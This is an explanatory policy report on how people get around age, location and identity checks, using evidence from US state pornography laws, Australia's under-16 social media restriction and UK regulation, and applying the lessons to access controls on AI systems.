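# How user circumvention limits access-based controls on AI systems

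## What access-based controls are and how users get around them

An access-based control is a rule or technical check that lets people use a service only if they have a required attribute, such as a minimum age, a location in a permitted country or a verified identity. A shop assistant who asks for ID before selling alcohol applies one. The best-known online examples concern children. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws behind them. Germany has required age verification for pornography since 2002, the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires pornographic websites to confirm that users are at least 18, and Australia began keeping under-16s off social media in December 2025. Companies that offer AI models now apply such controls to their users.

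Circumvention is the continued use of a restricted service by people whom the restriction is meant to exclude or check. It includes a 15-year-old who gets past an age gate and a 40-year-old who is allowed in but bypasses the gate to avoid handing over a passport. There may be many such adults. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2025 UK poll in which large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% of people were willing to show proof of age for social media and 19% for dating apps. A high rate of circumvention therefore does not necessarily mean a high rate of children getting in.

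### Controls on people and controls on content

A content control restricts what a service shows or produces, regardless of who is asking. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a virologist and a terrorist get the same refusal. People get around a content control by changing the request, such as by rewording it until the model answers. They get around an access control by appearing to have the required attribute or by going through somebody who has it.

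UK pornography rules include both kinds of control. *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, covers AI tools that generate images and other media. A company whose tool exists to make pornography must check its users' ages. A company whose general-purpose tool could make pornography can instead stop the tool from doing so. Ofcom suggests blocking certain words in prompts, running classifiers that catch pornographic output before the user sees it, and removing pornography from the training data. If these measures work, the company needs no age gate under this part of the law, but forbidding such use in the terms of service is not enough.

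The same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that a system that looks only at content will therefore refuse some legitimate users and answer some malicious ones. The paper proposes combining content and access controls. A classifier sorts the model's output into content categories, and the system then verifies whether the user holds the credentials for that category. Lueks and colleagues describe the protection of children in much the same way, as a classification of users, a classification of content, and a mechanism that matches them.

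An access control provides a fact about the user that the content alone cannot. Someone has to establish that fact, and it has to be true of the person actually using the system.

### What each check proves

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, split establishing who someone is into three steps: resolution (checking that the claimed identity picks out one real person), validation (checking that the evidence is genuine and accurate) and verification (checking that the evidence belongs to the applicant presenting it). Most everyday checks skip at least one of these steps.

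A typed birth date does not prove the user's real age. Age assurance, in the broad sense, means any method of establishing a user's age, and a typed date is its weakest form. The UK Act defines the term more narrowly and excludes self-declaration. Other laws still rely on self-declaration. Lawfare reports that the US children's privacy rule lets services rely on the age a user declares, and that a California law due to take effect in 2027 will have operating systems ask the user or a guardian for an age bracket when a new device is set up. Minors' devices can then send websites and apps a signal based on that one typed answer.

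For a phone check, the service sends a short code to a number and the user types it in. A correct code shows that the user can read messages sent to that number, but not whose number it is or whether the user has others. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* notes that families often share the phone that receives the codes. It advises public-facing services to let several people register the same device, though a service may cap the number of accounts per device to limit fraud.

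UK mobile networks block adult websites by default until the customer proves they are an adult. A website can use this as an age check by checking with the network whether the block is still on. If it is off, the phone's "recorded user" is over 18, but that may be a parent who set up the contract for a child.

Card checks rely on checks that a bank has already made. In the UK only adults can get a credit card, so the issuing bank's confirmation that a card is valid is evidence that the cardholder is an adult. Ofcom notes that having the card's details is not evidence that the user is the cardholder. It recommends adding a one-time passcode, but the check then depends on who is holding the cardholder's phone. Debit cards are not evidence of adulthood, because minors can have them. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, Ofcom also raises the problem that 16-year-olds cannot use a credit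 card to prove their age, which matters because the UK government plans to bar under-16s from some social media.

Location checks usually rely on the visitor's internet address. Commercial databases match blocks of these numerical addresses to countries, and the operator looks up the visitor's address to decide whether to allow the connection. The lookup shows where the traffic appears to come from, but it doesn't establish the person's location, citizenship or residence. A VPN (virtual private network) exploits this gap by routing traffic through another place, which the operator then sees as the user's location.

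VPNs undermine age checks too. Platforms tend to check ages only where the law forces them to, so a user who appears to be in a country without such a law is not checked. Lueks and colleagues expect VPNs to persist and count them among the limits on what any age check can achieve. They also note that moving a Google or Apple account to another country is much harder than opening a porn site through a VPN, which suggests that a location tied to a long-lived account is more reliable than one read from a single visit.

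Facial age estimation uses a machine-learning model to guess a person's age from a photo or video. It works for people who have no documents, and it was the most widely offered method among the 32 services that Ofcom examined for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). In NIST tests from 2024, which Lueks and colleagues cite, even the best algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average, and every algorithm placed fewer than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age.

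To allow for errors in age estimation, Ofcom suggests a "challenge age" set well above the legal one. For example, if testing shows a significant risk that the system will misjudge a 17-year-old by seven years, the operator sets the threshold at 25 and sends everyone who looks younger to a different check. Fewer children get through, but many adults in their early twenties have to take a second check. Operators can also add liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera and so catches a photo or recording of somebody older. Even a perfect estimate would not prove that the person in front of the camera is the one who will use the account later.

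Age inference needs no action from the user. The platform runs a model over the account's history (searches, posts, contacts, viewing) to estimate whether the user is a child or an adult. An adult result shows only that the account looks like an adult's, and Lueks and colleagues doubt that behaviour often distinguishes a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Ofcom rejects inference for enforcing a minimum age because a child has to sign up and use the service for a while before the platform has any data to infer from.

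Because inference can run continuously, a change in habits may reveal that an adult's account has passed to a child, and the platform can then ask for fresh proof. Lueks and colleagues find no other approach that might detect such a handover. However, in a 2024 Australian survey that they cite, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks their activity to guess their age.

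Checking an identity document against a live selfie comes closest to completing all three of NIST's steps. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a picture or video of their face, which software compares with the photo on the document. If the document is genuine and the faces match, the check ties the applicant to a real person. The check is less reliable against better forgeries. At the middle of its three assurance levels, which allows fully remote checks, NIST aims to stop basic falsification and the use of stolen documents. To guard against advanced falsification, it requires a face-to-face session with a trained agent. Confirming someone's identity also doesn't show that they have good intentions, which matters more for access to a dangerous AI capability than for access to a website with a minimum age.

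### The gap between the check and the use

Nearly all of these checks happen once, but the use they are supposed to govern goes on for months. After that, the service relies on a login. According to a companion NIST volume on authentication, a login shows only that somebody controls the account's password or device. The protections NIST specifies are meant to stop thieves, not an account holder who willingly gives the credentials away, and the agency sees very few technical controls that could detect or prevent that.

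Services widen the gap when they store the result of one check and rely on it afterwards, which seems to be common. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The monthly total peaked in August and then fell gradually. Ofcom infers that many of the services probably kept the first result instead of checking again.

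Storing the result of an age check makes it easier for an adult to pass the check and a child to do the browsing, which Lueks and colleagues call "adult by proxy". The adult need not be a parent. Repeating the check would make this harder, and Ofcom suggests it for that reason, but each repetition means more processing of faces and documents, which data protection law allows only where it is necessary and proportionate.

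### Four things that can happen to restricted use

Suppose a government limits companion chatbots to adults, and that Dana, a 15-year-old, has been spending five hours a week on each of two such chatbots.

The company behind one of the chatbots ignores the law, so Dana still spends five hours on that chatbot and has nothing to get around. This is provider non-compliance, a service's failure to apply a restriction that the law requires.

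The other company complies by installing a facial scan with liveness detection. Dana's 22-year-old cousin passes the scan and gives Dana the account. Dana uses it for three hours a week, which is circumvention. The cousin sometimes wants the account back, and on those evenings Dana spends an hour on the chatbot that never added a check. This is substitution, a switch from a restricted service to one without the restriction. Dana spends the tenth hour on something else, which is cessation, the part of earlier use that stops.

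Dana continues nine of the original ten hours of use, so leakage, the share of earlier use that continues by any route, is 90%. The example uses proportions from a study of adult websites. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) estimated that, of every 100 hours of earlier use, about 50 stayed on non-compliant sites, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to non-compliant sites and 10 stopped.

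Dana's case also shows how easily the count of minors can go wrong. The company that obeyed the law has no minors in its records because the scan measured the cousin's face, so its figures suggest the restriction works perfectly. Meanwhile, the company that broke the law has gained an hour of use a week.

The distinctions also matter for policy because no single remedy works on all four. Enforcement can affect the company that never installed a face scan, but a better scan can't. Better scans might end the arrangement with the cousin, but Dana would then have three more hours to spend and an unchecked chatbot already on the phone. Stricter checks will turn some circumvention into substitution, and how much depends on how good the alternatives are.

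Substitution can be legal. For example, a user might switch from a restricted chatbot to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. There may then be no provider to apply a check. If the restriction is a company's own policy and no law requires it, provider non-compliance is not a possible outcome, which leaves the other three.

### The attributes that matter for AI

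Restrictions on AI access now depend on five attributes: the user's age, country, verified identity and professional role, and the ownership of the company seeking access. A firm in a permitted country may have owners in an excluded one, and a role such as security researcher or biologist can justify access to a capability withheld from the public. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers identity and role in its plan for models with dual-use capabilities. The developer first decides which uses merit access, then vets the user's identity and trustworthiness, for example by checking government-issued ID. This resembles the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, which require banks to identify customers, assess their risk and monitor what they do.

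The checks described above deal with individual people, and they fit two of the five attributes badly. A face scan does not show who owns a company, and a passport does not record whether its holder works in a laboratory. NIST's procedure for proving identity applies only to people, not organisations. Access through an API (application programming interface), which lets software use an AI model, adds a further difficulty. NIST's identity guidelines do not explicitly address access to APIs on a person's behalf. A provider can verify the customer who opens an API account and still not know who is using the product that the customer built on it, or whether the customer is a reseller that buys access and sells it on.

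## Measuring how much use survives a restriction

The proportions in Dana's case come from data on US state pornography laws, the most detailed record so far of what people do when they lose access to a website. Brown and colleagues followed about 550,000 devices through a series of these closures.

Louisiana's age-verification law for pornographic websites took effect in January 2023, and 24 more states had similar laws by the end of 2025. Most cover websites where at least a third of the content is pornographic, and they require proof that a user is at least 18, such as an identity document. In nearly all of these states, Pornhub, the most visited adult site, responded by blocking everyone whose internet address appears to be there, including adults. The Czech company that owns the next two largest sites kept running them without age checks, apparently expecting that a state law would be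 hard to enforce abroad.

Pornhub's block shuts out adults as well as children. The study therefore measures how people respond to losing a website, and provides little evidence about how well an age check separates children from adults.

### A panel with fixed home locations

The browsing records come from Comscore, an American company that measures web audiences, and run from 2022 to 2024. Comscore recruits people through online advertisements, offers them rewards such as free software, and has them install a meter that logs which sites their device visits and for how long. It also records a home area for each device, which stays the same however the device's traffic is routed.

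The fixed home area lets the study detect VPN use. If somebody in Houston reaches Pornhub through a VPN server in New York, Google's search statistics and many web traffic datasets would count that person in New York instead of Texas, because they locate people by internet address. An analyst who compares Texas with New York would then count the error twice, because measured use is too low in Texas and too high in New York. The Comscore meter runs on the device, so it logs the visit in Houston. Comscore confirmed to the researchers that a VPN does not stop the logging.

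Because the states acted at different times, Brown and colleagues could compare devices in each state Pornhub blocked with devices in states that had no block during the same weeks. They compared the 16 weeks before each block and about eight weeks after it, then pooled the results. The data end in 2024, so only 15 of the 25 states contribute. The method assumes that without the laws both groups of devices would have followed the same path, and they did move closely together in the months before each block.

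The main estimates compare weeks four to eight after a block with the four weeks before it. Time on Pornhub fell by 0.76 minutes per device per week, or 54%, from an average of 1.40. The averages are low because two-thirds of the devices never opened an adult site during the study. Time across all adult sites fell by 0.50 minutes from 6.34, or about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 11%. The fall across all adult sites was only 0.21 minutes in the first month. The data end at week eight, so they don't show whether the effect kept growing or wore off.

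### Where the minutes went

To separate the four outcomes, the researchers limited the analysis to the 25 most used adult sites, which account for about three-quarters of the time spent on adult sites. They counted a site as complying if it restricted access in any way in states with a law.

Before the blocks, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on these 25 sites. Of that, 2.29 minutes (49%) went to sites that ignored the law. The blocks could affect only the remaining 2.39 minutes, which went to complying sites.

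Brown and colleagues count all the time that remained on complying sites as circumvention, the rise at non-complying sites as substitution, and the drop in the total as cessation. Of the 2.39 minutes, circumvention accounted for 1.41 minutes (59%), and substitution and cessation for 0.49 minutes (21%) each. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

The table shows weekly minutes per device. Some of the figures follow by subtraction from the published ones.

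| Sites | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | 0.64 | −0.76 |
| Other complying sites | 0.99 | 0.77 | −0.22 |
| Non-complying sites | 2.29 | 2.78 | +0.49 |
| All 25 sites | 4.68 | 4.19 | −0.49 |

The laws cut total use of adult sites by about a tenth, although use of Pornhub alone fell by more than half. Almost all of the substitution went to the two big sites that had never changed anything, and the study found no sign of people moving to the 200,000 or so smaller adult sites.

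### The leakage formula

The same arithmetic works for any restriction. Let n be the share of earlier use on services that do not comply, c the share of restricted use that continues by circumvention, and s the share of restricted use that moves to services without the restriction. The restriction reaches only 1 − n of earlier use, and of the part it reaches, 1 − c − s stops. Multiplying the two gives

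total reduction = (1 − n)(1 − c − s)

With n = 0.49, c = 0.59 and s = 0.21, the reduction is 0.51 × 0.20 = 0.102, or about 10%, and leakage is the other 90%. (The 8% figure above is the same half-minute as a share of time on all adult sites, while the 10% is a share of time on the top 25.) By the same formula, the laws would have stopped only 51% of use even if nobody had used a VPN or switched sites, because the rest was on sites that ignored the laws.

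The share n has to be measured by use, and counting websites instead gives a very different answer. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* describes a crawl of the million most popular websites in August 2025, from Texas and Georgia, which have age-check laws, and from New York, which doesn't. Among sites that label themselves as adult, the crawler detected an age-check service on 14.8% in Texas and 13.7% in Georgia. These are lower bounds, because the crawler could miss a check behind a login, and a site that blocks a whole state may not run any such service. But even if the true figure were somewhat higher, most adult sites would not be complying, and putting n = 0.85 into the formula gives a reduction of 3%. The reduction in the panel is about three times as large, because people spend most of their time on a few large sites and some of the largest did comply.

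Setting n to zero in the formula doesn't reliably predict the effect of a better-enforced law, because c and s would change too. The formula gives 1 × 0.20, a reduction of 20%, or double the measured one. Half the market was open when the researchers measured c and s, and s is the share of restricted use that moved to that open half. If every large site complied, those users would have to do something else. If they all turned to VPNs, c would rise to 0.80, s would fall to zero and the reduction would still be 20%. If they all gave up, it would be 41%. It could also be below 20%, since people who had no reason to look for obscure sites while two famous ones were open might start looking.

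Another problem with the prediction is that nobody has measured how many people in the newly restricted half of the market would use a VPN. They have been using the non-complying sites all along, so they have never needed one for this.

Compliance also gets harder to secure as more sites comply, because the last large site to hold out would receive more of the traffic diverted from complying sites than any non-complying site does now. After the blocks, viewing time rose by about a third on the largest non-complying site and by about a fifth on the next largest. Georgia Tech also notes that friction on complying sites sends visitors, and therefore revenue, to sites that don't comply.

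Lowering c has the same difficulty. Pornhub's owner advocates device-based checks, in which a phone stores a verified age and passes it to any adult site it opens, even over a VPN. If that ended circumvention, the formula would give a reduction of about 40% if everybody affected stopped watching, but the reduction would stay at 10% if they all moved to non-complying sites. Brown and colleagues note that a device check does nothing to keep people from sites that ignore it.

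### How much of the 59% is circumvention

The study measures time spent on complying sites after they restricted access and infers that VPNs explain it, but it doesn't observe VPN use directly. The inference is reasonable for Pornhub, because the site was closed to the whole state and anyone still watching must have appeared to be elsewhere. Even so, some of the remaining minutes have more ordinary explanations.

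One source of apparent circumvention is devices assigned to the wrong state. Comscore's areas sometimes cross state lines, and the researchers assigned each area to the state with most of its people, so some devices counted as "blocked" belong to people who live over the border. When the researchers kept only areas with more than 80% of their population in one state, the fall in Pornhub time grew from 54% to 60%, so the share that survived shrank from 46% to 40%. The researchers treat their estimates as stable across the two samples, and the total reduction is almost the same in both. But excluding the more mixed areas removed about an eighth of the apparent circumvention on Pornhub, and excluding every area that crosses a state line might remove more.

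The smaller complying sites raise a bigger doubt. As the table shows, they kept 0.77 of their 0.99 minutes, or 78%, against 46% for Pornhub. It would be odd if people went to more trouble to reach less popular sites. More likely, many of these sites added an age check and stayed open, so adults could show ID and carry on without circumventing anything. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts such people as circumventing, but expect them to be few because Pornhub accounts for the vast majority of time on complying sites. By their own figures, its share is 59%. They also classified sites partly by checking whether content was open in May 2026, well over a year after the data end. A site that introduced its check in 2025 would have been open throughout the study, and all of its traffic would count as circumvention.

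For a service that blocks a whole state, 40% to 46% is therefore a better estimate of c than 59%, though it is probably still a little high. These doubts don't affect the 10% total, because the researchers measured the change in total minutes directly rather than calculating it from c and s.

### Who and what the panel leaves out

Comscore has no data on devices that belong to minors, the people the laws are for. Brown and colleagues use two kinds of indirect evidence, which conflict. Adults aged 18 to 24, whose habits are presumably closest to a teenager's, cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But on desktop computers, use fell more in households with children than in households without, which could mean that children on the family computer gave up more readily than adults do. Both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level,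 but not by much (p = 0.045 and p = 0.026). Asking minors gives more direct evidence, though it has the usual drawbacks of self-report.

 The household comparison is the weaker of the two, because a shared desktop says little about what a 15-year-old does on a phone.

Phones and tablets make up only 13% of the devices in the panel but just over half of the recorded time on adult sites, and Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. The reduction was 15% or less in every group examined, including phones, so the effect would probably still be small with a different mix of devices.

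The meter also misses private browsing, the browser mode that keeps no history. Private browsing does not hide a user's location, so it does not get around the block, and the percentages would still hold if people used it equally before and after. But if some people who started using a VPN also started browsing privately, the study would record them as having stopped. The researchers found that visits to a privacy-focused search engine did not rise after the blocks, which is some reassurance, although using such a search engine is not the same as browsing privately.

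"Stopped" here means stopped visiting websites that Comscore classes as adult, a category that excludes social media and subscription platforms that carry a lot of pornography. Time on two such platforms rose after the blocks, but the estimates are imprecise, and across the three platforms tested they add up to less than half of the lost time. Some of the 10% is therefore probably substitution that the decomposition does not count.

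### What search and traffic data can show

Before the panel study, most of the evidence came from Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in a given place and week. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared each state that had an age-verification law with a group of states that didn't, weighted to match that state's past searches. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than in the comparison group, while searches for the largest non-complying site were 48.1% higher and searches for "VPN" were 23.6% higher.

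The direction of these changes is hard to dispute. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then reran the analysis in 3,200 variations. The fall for Pornhub appeared in 98% of its variations and the rise for VPNs in about 81%. The exceptions all came from variations that dated the change from when a law passed rather than when it took effect.

The sizes of these changes are less reliable. Google Trends scores each term from 0 to 100 against its own peak, so a 51% fall in one term and a 48% rise in another do not cancel out. The study's 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, addresses this by noting that Pornhub used to get about three times as many searches as its rival. On that ratio, searches for the two sites together fell by about a quarter. In the Comscore panel, time on the same two sites fell by 19% and time on the top 25 fell by 10%, so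 the effect looks smaller when a study covers more of the market.

Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide searches for each site correlated with its traffic at above 0.8 over five years. But a block changes why people search. Newcomers have to look a site up, while regular visitors use a bookmark, which may be why searches for the non-complying site rose by 48% but viewing time rose by only 33%.

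Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, where the state's digital ID system could confirm that a user was over 18 without revealing much else. In their results, searches for Pornhub there still fell steeply and searches for its non-complying rival rose, but the overall change in VPN searches was too small to distinguish from zero. Louisiana is only one state, and the first to require these checks. Still, this suggests that when users can pass a check but would rather not, they mostly go to a site without one.

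Brown and colleagues describe two other studies. Spencer's 2025 paper, *Age Verification Laws, Firm Responses, and Porn Consumption*, also uses Google Trends and finds the same shift from complying to non-complying sites. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Are You 18?* (2026), use website traffic from five states with laws and ten without, and find fewer visits overall to 24 popular adult sites. Traffic data measure behaviour more directly than searches do, but they count visits, not minutes. If a dataset locates visitors by IP address, a fall in a state's traffic also includes everyone who turned on a VPN. That may help explain why complying companies have reported losing 80% or more of their traffic, while the panel shows a 54% fall in time spent on Pornhub.

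### Why VPN searches are not a circumvention rate

*Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025), published by the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, found that searches for "VPN" rose by about 47% in the week Pornhub blocked a state and stayed elevated for about 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and also stayed elevated. Ford concludes that the laws are easy to evade and that their drawbacks probably outweigh their benefits.

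The 47% rise in searches does not confirm the panel's finding that 46% of Pornhub time survived, because the two figures measure different things. A circumvention rate needs a denominator, the amount of use that the restriction covers, and Google Trends provides neither that nor a count of people. A 47% rise in searches could come from a few thousand people or a few hundred thousand.

Searches for VPNs can overstate circumvention, because some people look them up out of curiosity or after reading about the law and never use one. Searches can also understate it badly, because people who already have a VPN can get past a block without searching for anything. Surveys that Ford and Lang and colleagues cite put VPN use among American adults at between 32% and 46%, often for privacy.

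The timing of the searches is also misleading. People look for a VPN once and may then use it for years, so a fall in searches after 20 weeks is to be expected whether they kept using their VPNs or lost interest. A search made through a VPN may also be counted in another state. VPN downloads, the usual evidence when the UK's checks began in July 2025, have the same problems, except that they avoid the last one if the app store goes by the account's country.

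Ford's cost-benefit calculation shows how treating VPN use as a measure of evasion can lead to errors. It weighs the harm avoided among minors who stop watching against the loss to adults who stop. By Ford's estimate there are about 25 adult viewers for every minor, so the benefits exceed the losses only if the law deters minors at a much higher rate than adults or the harm to a minor is much larger than the loss to an adult. Ford puts the ratio of the minors' deterrence rate to the adults' at 1.25, apparently by dividing VPN use among the young (about 40%) by VPN use among adults (32%). But if minors use VPNs more, the law deters them less, and the ratio should be below one. It would be about 0.9 on the crude assumption that everybody with a VPN evades the block and everybody else stops watching. This correction strengthens Ford's case against the laws. The assumption is still wrong, though,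 because in the panel about half of the time lost by complying sites went to other adult sites.

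## Age checks: who still gets in, and why

The Comscore panel has no devices that belong to minors, so it provides little evidence of how well age checks work on children. Australian and UK researchers have since questioned children directly, and one UK study also recorded which sites children open. A child can get past an age limit because the service makes no real check, because the check misjudges the child's age, or because the child evades a check that would otherwise have worked. In both countries, missing checks explain more of children's remaining access than evasion does, although evasion gets most of the public attention.

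### Accounts and use in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, named ten platforms it considers covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. A platform that breaks the law risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and a parent cannot consent on a child's behalf. The law restricts only accounts, so a 13-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in.

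The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, just before the law took effect and about three months afterwards. The share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used at least one in the previous four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. The number of account holders therefore fell by about 20% and the number of users by about 5%, though these figures don't measure hours of use. About three in five children used social media daily in both surveys.

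Most children who lost their accounts kept using the platforms. About 13% of the sample had an account before the law and none after it, including 10% who still used a platform without their own account and 3% who had stopped using the platforms. The pattern was clearest on YouTube, where account holding fell from 33.2% to 23.3% but use fell only from 78.0% to 73.6%. The drop in use was not statistically significant.

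The survey also found some signs of substitution. Use of Pinterest, which the regulator did not list, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Use of Reddit also rose, although it is on the list. Children did not report using AI chatbots more often. The study has no comparison group, because the law applied to every Australian child at once, so some of these changes may have happened without the law or may result from surveying at a different time of year.

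Parents' reports are more encouraging than children's. *Social Media Minimum Age*, a compliance update published by the eSafety Commissioner in March 2026, includes a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. These parents reported that account ownership among their children fell from 49.7% before the law to 31.3% after it. The younger age range explains some of the difference from children's reports, but parents also seem to know less about their children's use than they did before the law. Among parents whose children said they had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the law took effect.

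Platforms' own counts of closed accounts are even harder to interpret, because many children have several accounts, some of them unused. The platforms told the regulator that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, but that figure does not show how many children lost access. Neither does Meta's count of 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts removed in the law's first year, reported in The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

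### Why children still had accounts

In the evaluation, the 357 children who still had an account could choose more than one reason for keeping it. The table sorts their answers by type of failure, a grouping the regulator does not use.

| Reason | Share of children with an account | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% | No check |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | No check beyond a typed date |
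| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% | Error |
| They used another method, such as a disguise or someone else's ID | 12.0% | Evasion |
| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% | Evasion |
| They opened a new account after the platform closed the old one | 8.5% | Evasion |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% | Evasion |
| The platform kept the account open after a parent reported it | 4.1% | No action |
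| The platform restored the account on appeal | 2.5% | Error |

At most 38.8% of the children evaded a check. That figure is the sum of the four kinds of evasion, so the true share is lower if any child chose more than one. Half of the children had never faced a check. This was also the main reason in the parents' survey, where 66.8% of parents whose child still had an account said the platform had not asked.

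The 37.1% whose accounts listed a higher age are hard to classify. Many may have entered a false age before the law existed, although the regulator describes doing so as a way to get round the law. Social media services commonly set a minimum age of 13, so a child who joined at 11 already had a reason to enter a false one. Before the law took effect, the regulator also told platforms that a self-declared age was not sufficient on its own, so a platform that relies on that alone has done little to check age.

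Some of the children who "had not been asked" may have been misclassified as adults, because platforms also infer age from behaviour and a child classified as an adult sees no prompt. Ofcom says that some inference systems in the UK may have missed large numbers of children. The true share of errors in Australia is therefore probably above 18.2%, and the share with no check somewhat below 50.2%, but in both groups the platform failed and the child did nothing to get around a check.

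That does not settle whether the platforms broke the law. What counts as a reasonable step depends on the service and the available technology, and the courts make the final decision.

### Why age estimation fails near 16

The 18.2% is a share of the children who still had accounts. It leaves out everyone whom a check correctly turned away, so it is not the error rate of the checks. Calculating that rate would require the number of under-16s who took a check and the number who passed.

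A rough calculation shows how often a face scan could let through children under the age limit. Suppose the scan is wrong by three years on average, the low end of the errors for teenagers in NIST's tests, and its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. A child who has just turned 15 would then pass a threshold of 16 about 40% of the time, and a child who has just turned 13 about 21% of the time. The scan would also wrongly refuse about 40% of people who have just turned 17.

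Raising the threshold to 19 would cut the pass rate to about 14% for the 15-year-old and 6% for the 13-year-old. But about 70% of those 17-year-olds would fail the scan and need another way to prove their age. This makes a limit of 16 harder to enforce than a limit of 18, because the people sent to a second check are teenagers, who cannot get a credit card and may not have a passport. Real errors are less regular than this, and a platform's own system may do better or worse.

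Repeated attempts make an age check easier to pass. The eSafety Commissioner found that some platforms had let under-16s retry the same method until they got a result of 16 or over. If the 15-year-old in the example had three independent attempts, the chance of passing at least one would be about 78%. Estimates of the same face are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still at least as high as with one attempt.

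Some platforms also encouraged children to take a check even though their accounts already gave an age under 16. Scanning those children did little to help enforce the law, because the platforms could have closed the accounts based on the declared age. The main effect was to create a risk that honest children would be misjudged as 16 or older.

### How much the Australian law changed

Economists and psychologists who surveyed older children have produced a larger estimate of the law's effect. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, questioned 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April 2026. About 230 of them were 14 or 15, and therefore too young to hold accounts. Of these, 63.8% had used one of the ten platforms in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. The researchers assume that, without the law, the younger group would have used the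 platforms as much as the older one:

compliance = 1 − 63.8 / 87.1 ≈ 27%

"Compliance" here means that a teenager stayed off the platforms altogether, which the law doesn't require of anyone. A 15-year-old who watches videos without logging in therefore counts as a non-complier.

The compliance estimate depends on the comparison group. Use among the older Australians rises from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18, so 14- and 15-year-olds might have used the platforms less than the 87.1% average anyway. The estimate falls to 21% if the comparison is the 16-year-olds, and rises to 35% if it is American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom had used the platforms.

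The pattern by age is another reason for caution. Use was 57% at 14, 68% at 15 and 81% at 16. The 13-point rise at the legal limit is barely larger than the 11-point rise from 14 to 15. If the law kept many 15-year-olds off the platforms, the jump at 16 should be sharper. But American use was high at every age from 14 to 18, which suggests that growing up does not explain all of the Australian rise. With only about 230 children under the limit, the survey cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of age.

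The regulator's evaluation is the better guide to what changed because it compares children with their own earlier answers. Use fell by only about 5% in that evaluation. However, it includes younger children, and it counts anyone who opened a platform once in four weeks as a user, so it would miss a teenager who cut down from daily to occasional use.

Children might also hide what they do, so Bursztyn and colleagues used a randomised-response question, in which chance partly determines each answer. No single answer reveals what the respondent did, but the group's rate can still be calculated. This method gave a rate of 64.5%, almost the same as the direct question, although the researchers warn that people often misunderstand it. The teenagers also had little reason to lie, since only 22% of those under the limit thought they could face personal consequences.

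The most common workarounds in the survey were lying in response to an age prompt (57%), giving a false birth date at sign-up (44%), using a parent's or older sibling's account (42%) and using a VPN (30%). These figures are far higher than in the regulator's evaluation, where 7.4% of children with accounts gave a VPN as a reason for still having one, but the surveyed teenagers were older and were asked about methods they had seen as well as ones they had used. Three-quarters of those under the limit said getting round it was easy, but 64% had never had an account removed and so may not have needed to try.

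### The tipping-point argument

Bursztyn and colleagues argue that compliance will probably fall, because teenagers use social media to be with other teenagers. In a second survey, they asked 328 Australians aged 13 to 18 what share of their peers would have to stop using the platforms before they would stop themselves. Those under the age limit answered 68% on average, but believed that only about 30% had stopped.

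The researchers' model uses the full range of survey answers to estimate F(x), the share of teenagers who would stay off the platforms if a share x of their peers did. If 27% have stopped, some go back, because fewer than 27% would stay off when only 27% of their peers do. That leaves fewer peers off the platforms, which brings more teenagers back, until the share settles where x = F(x), at about 15%. A simpler question gives a similar result. About 42% of the teenagers who had stopped said they would start again if only a third of their peers were off the platforms. That would leave 58% of the 27%, or about 16% of all teenagers, off the platforms.

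The paper's curve doesn't support reading the 68% average as a tipping point above which compliance would grow by itself. F(x) lies below x across almost the whole range above 15%, so if enforcement got two-thirds of teenagers off the platforms, fewer than two-thirds would be content to stay off, and use would start to rise again. Compliance would last only if teenagers' thresholds fell, or if the platforms kept them out whether or not they wanted to leave.

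The model doesn't cover the second possibility because it treats staying off as a choice. The researchers note that stricter age checks or automated removal of accounts could change the outcome. Many children had never faced a check, so there was plenty of room to tighten enforcement.

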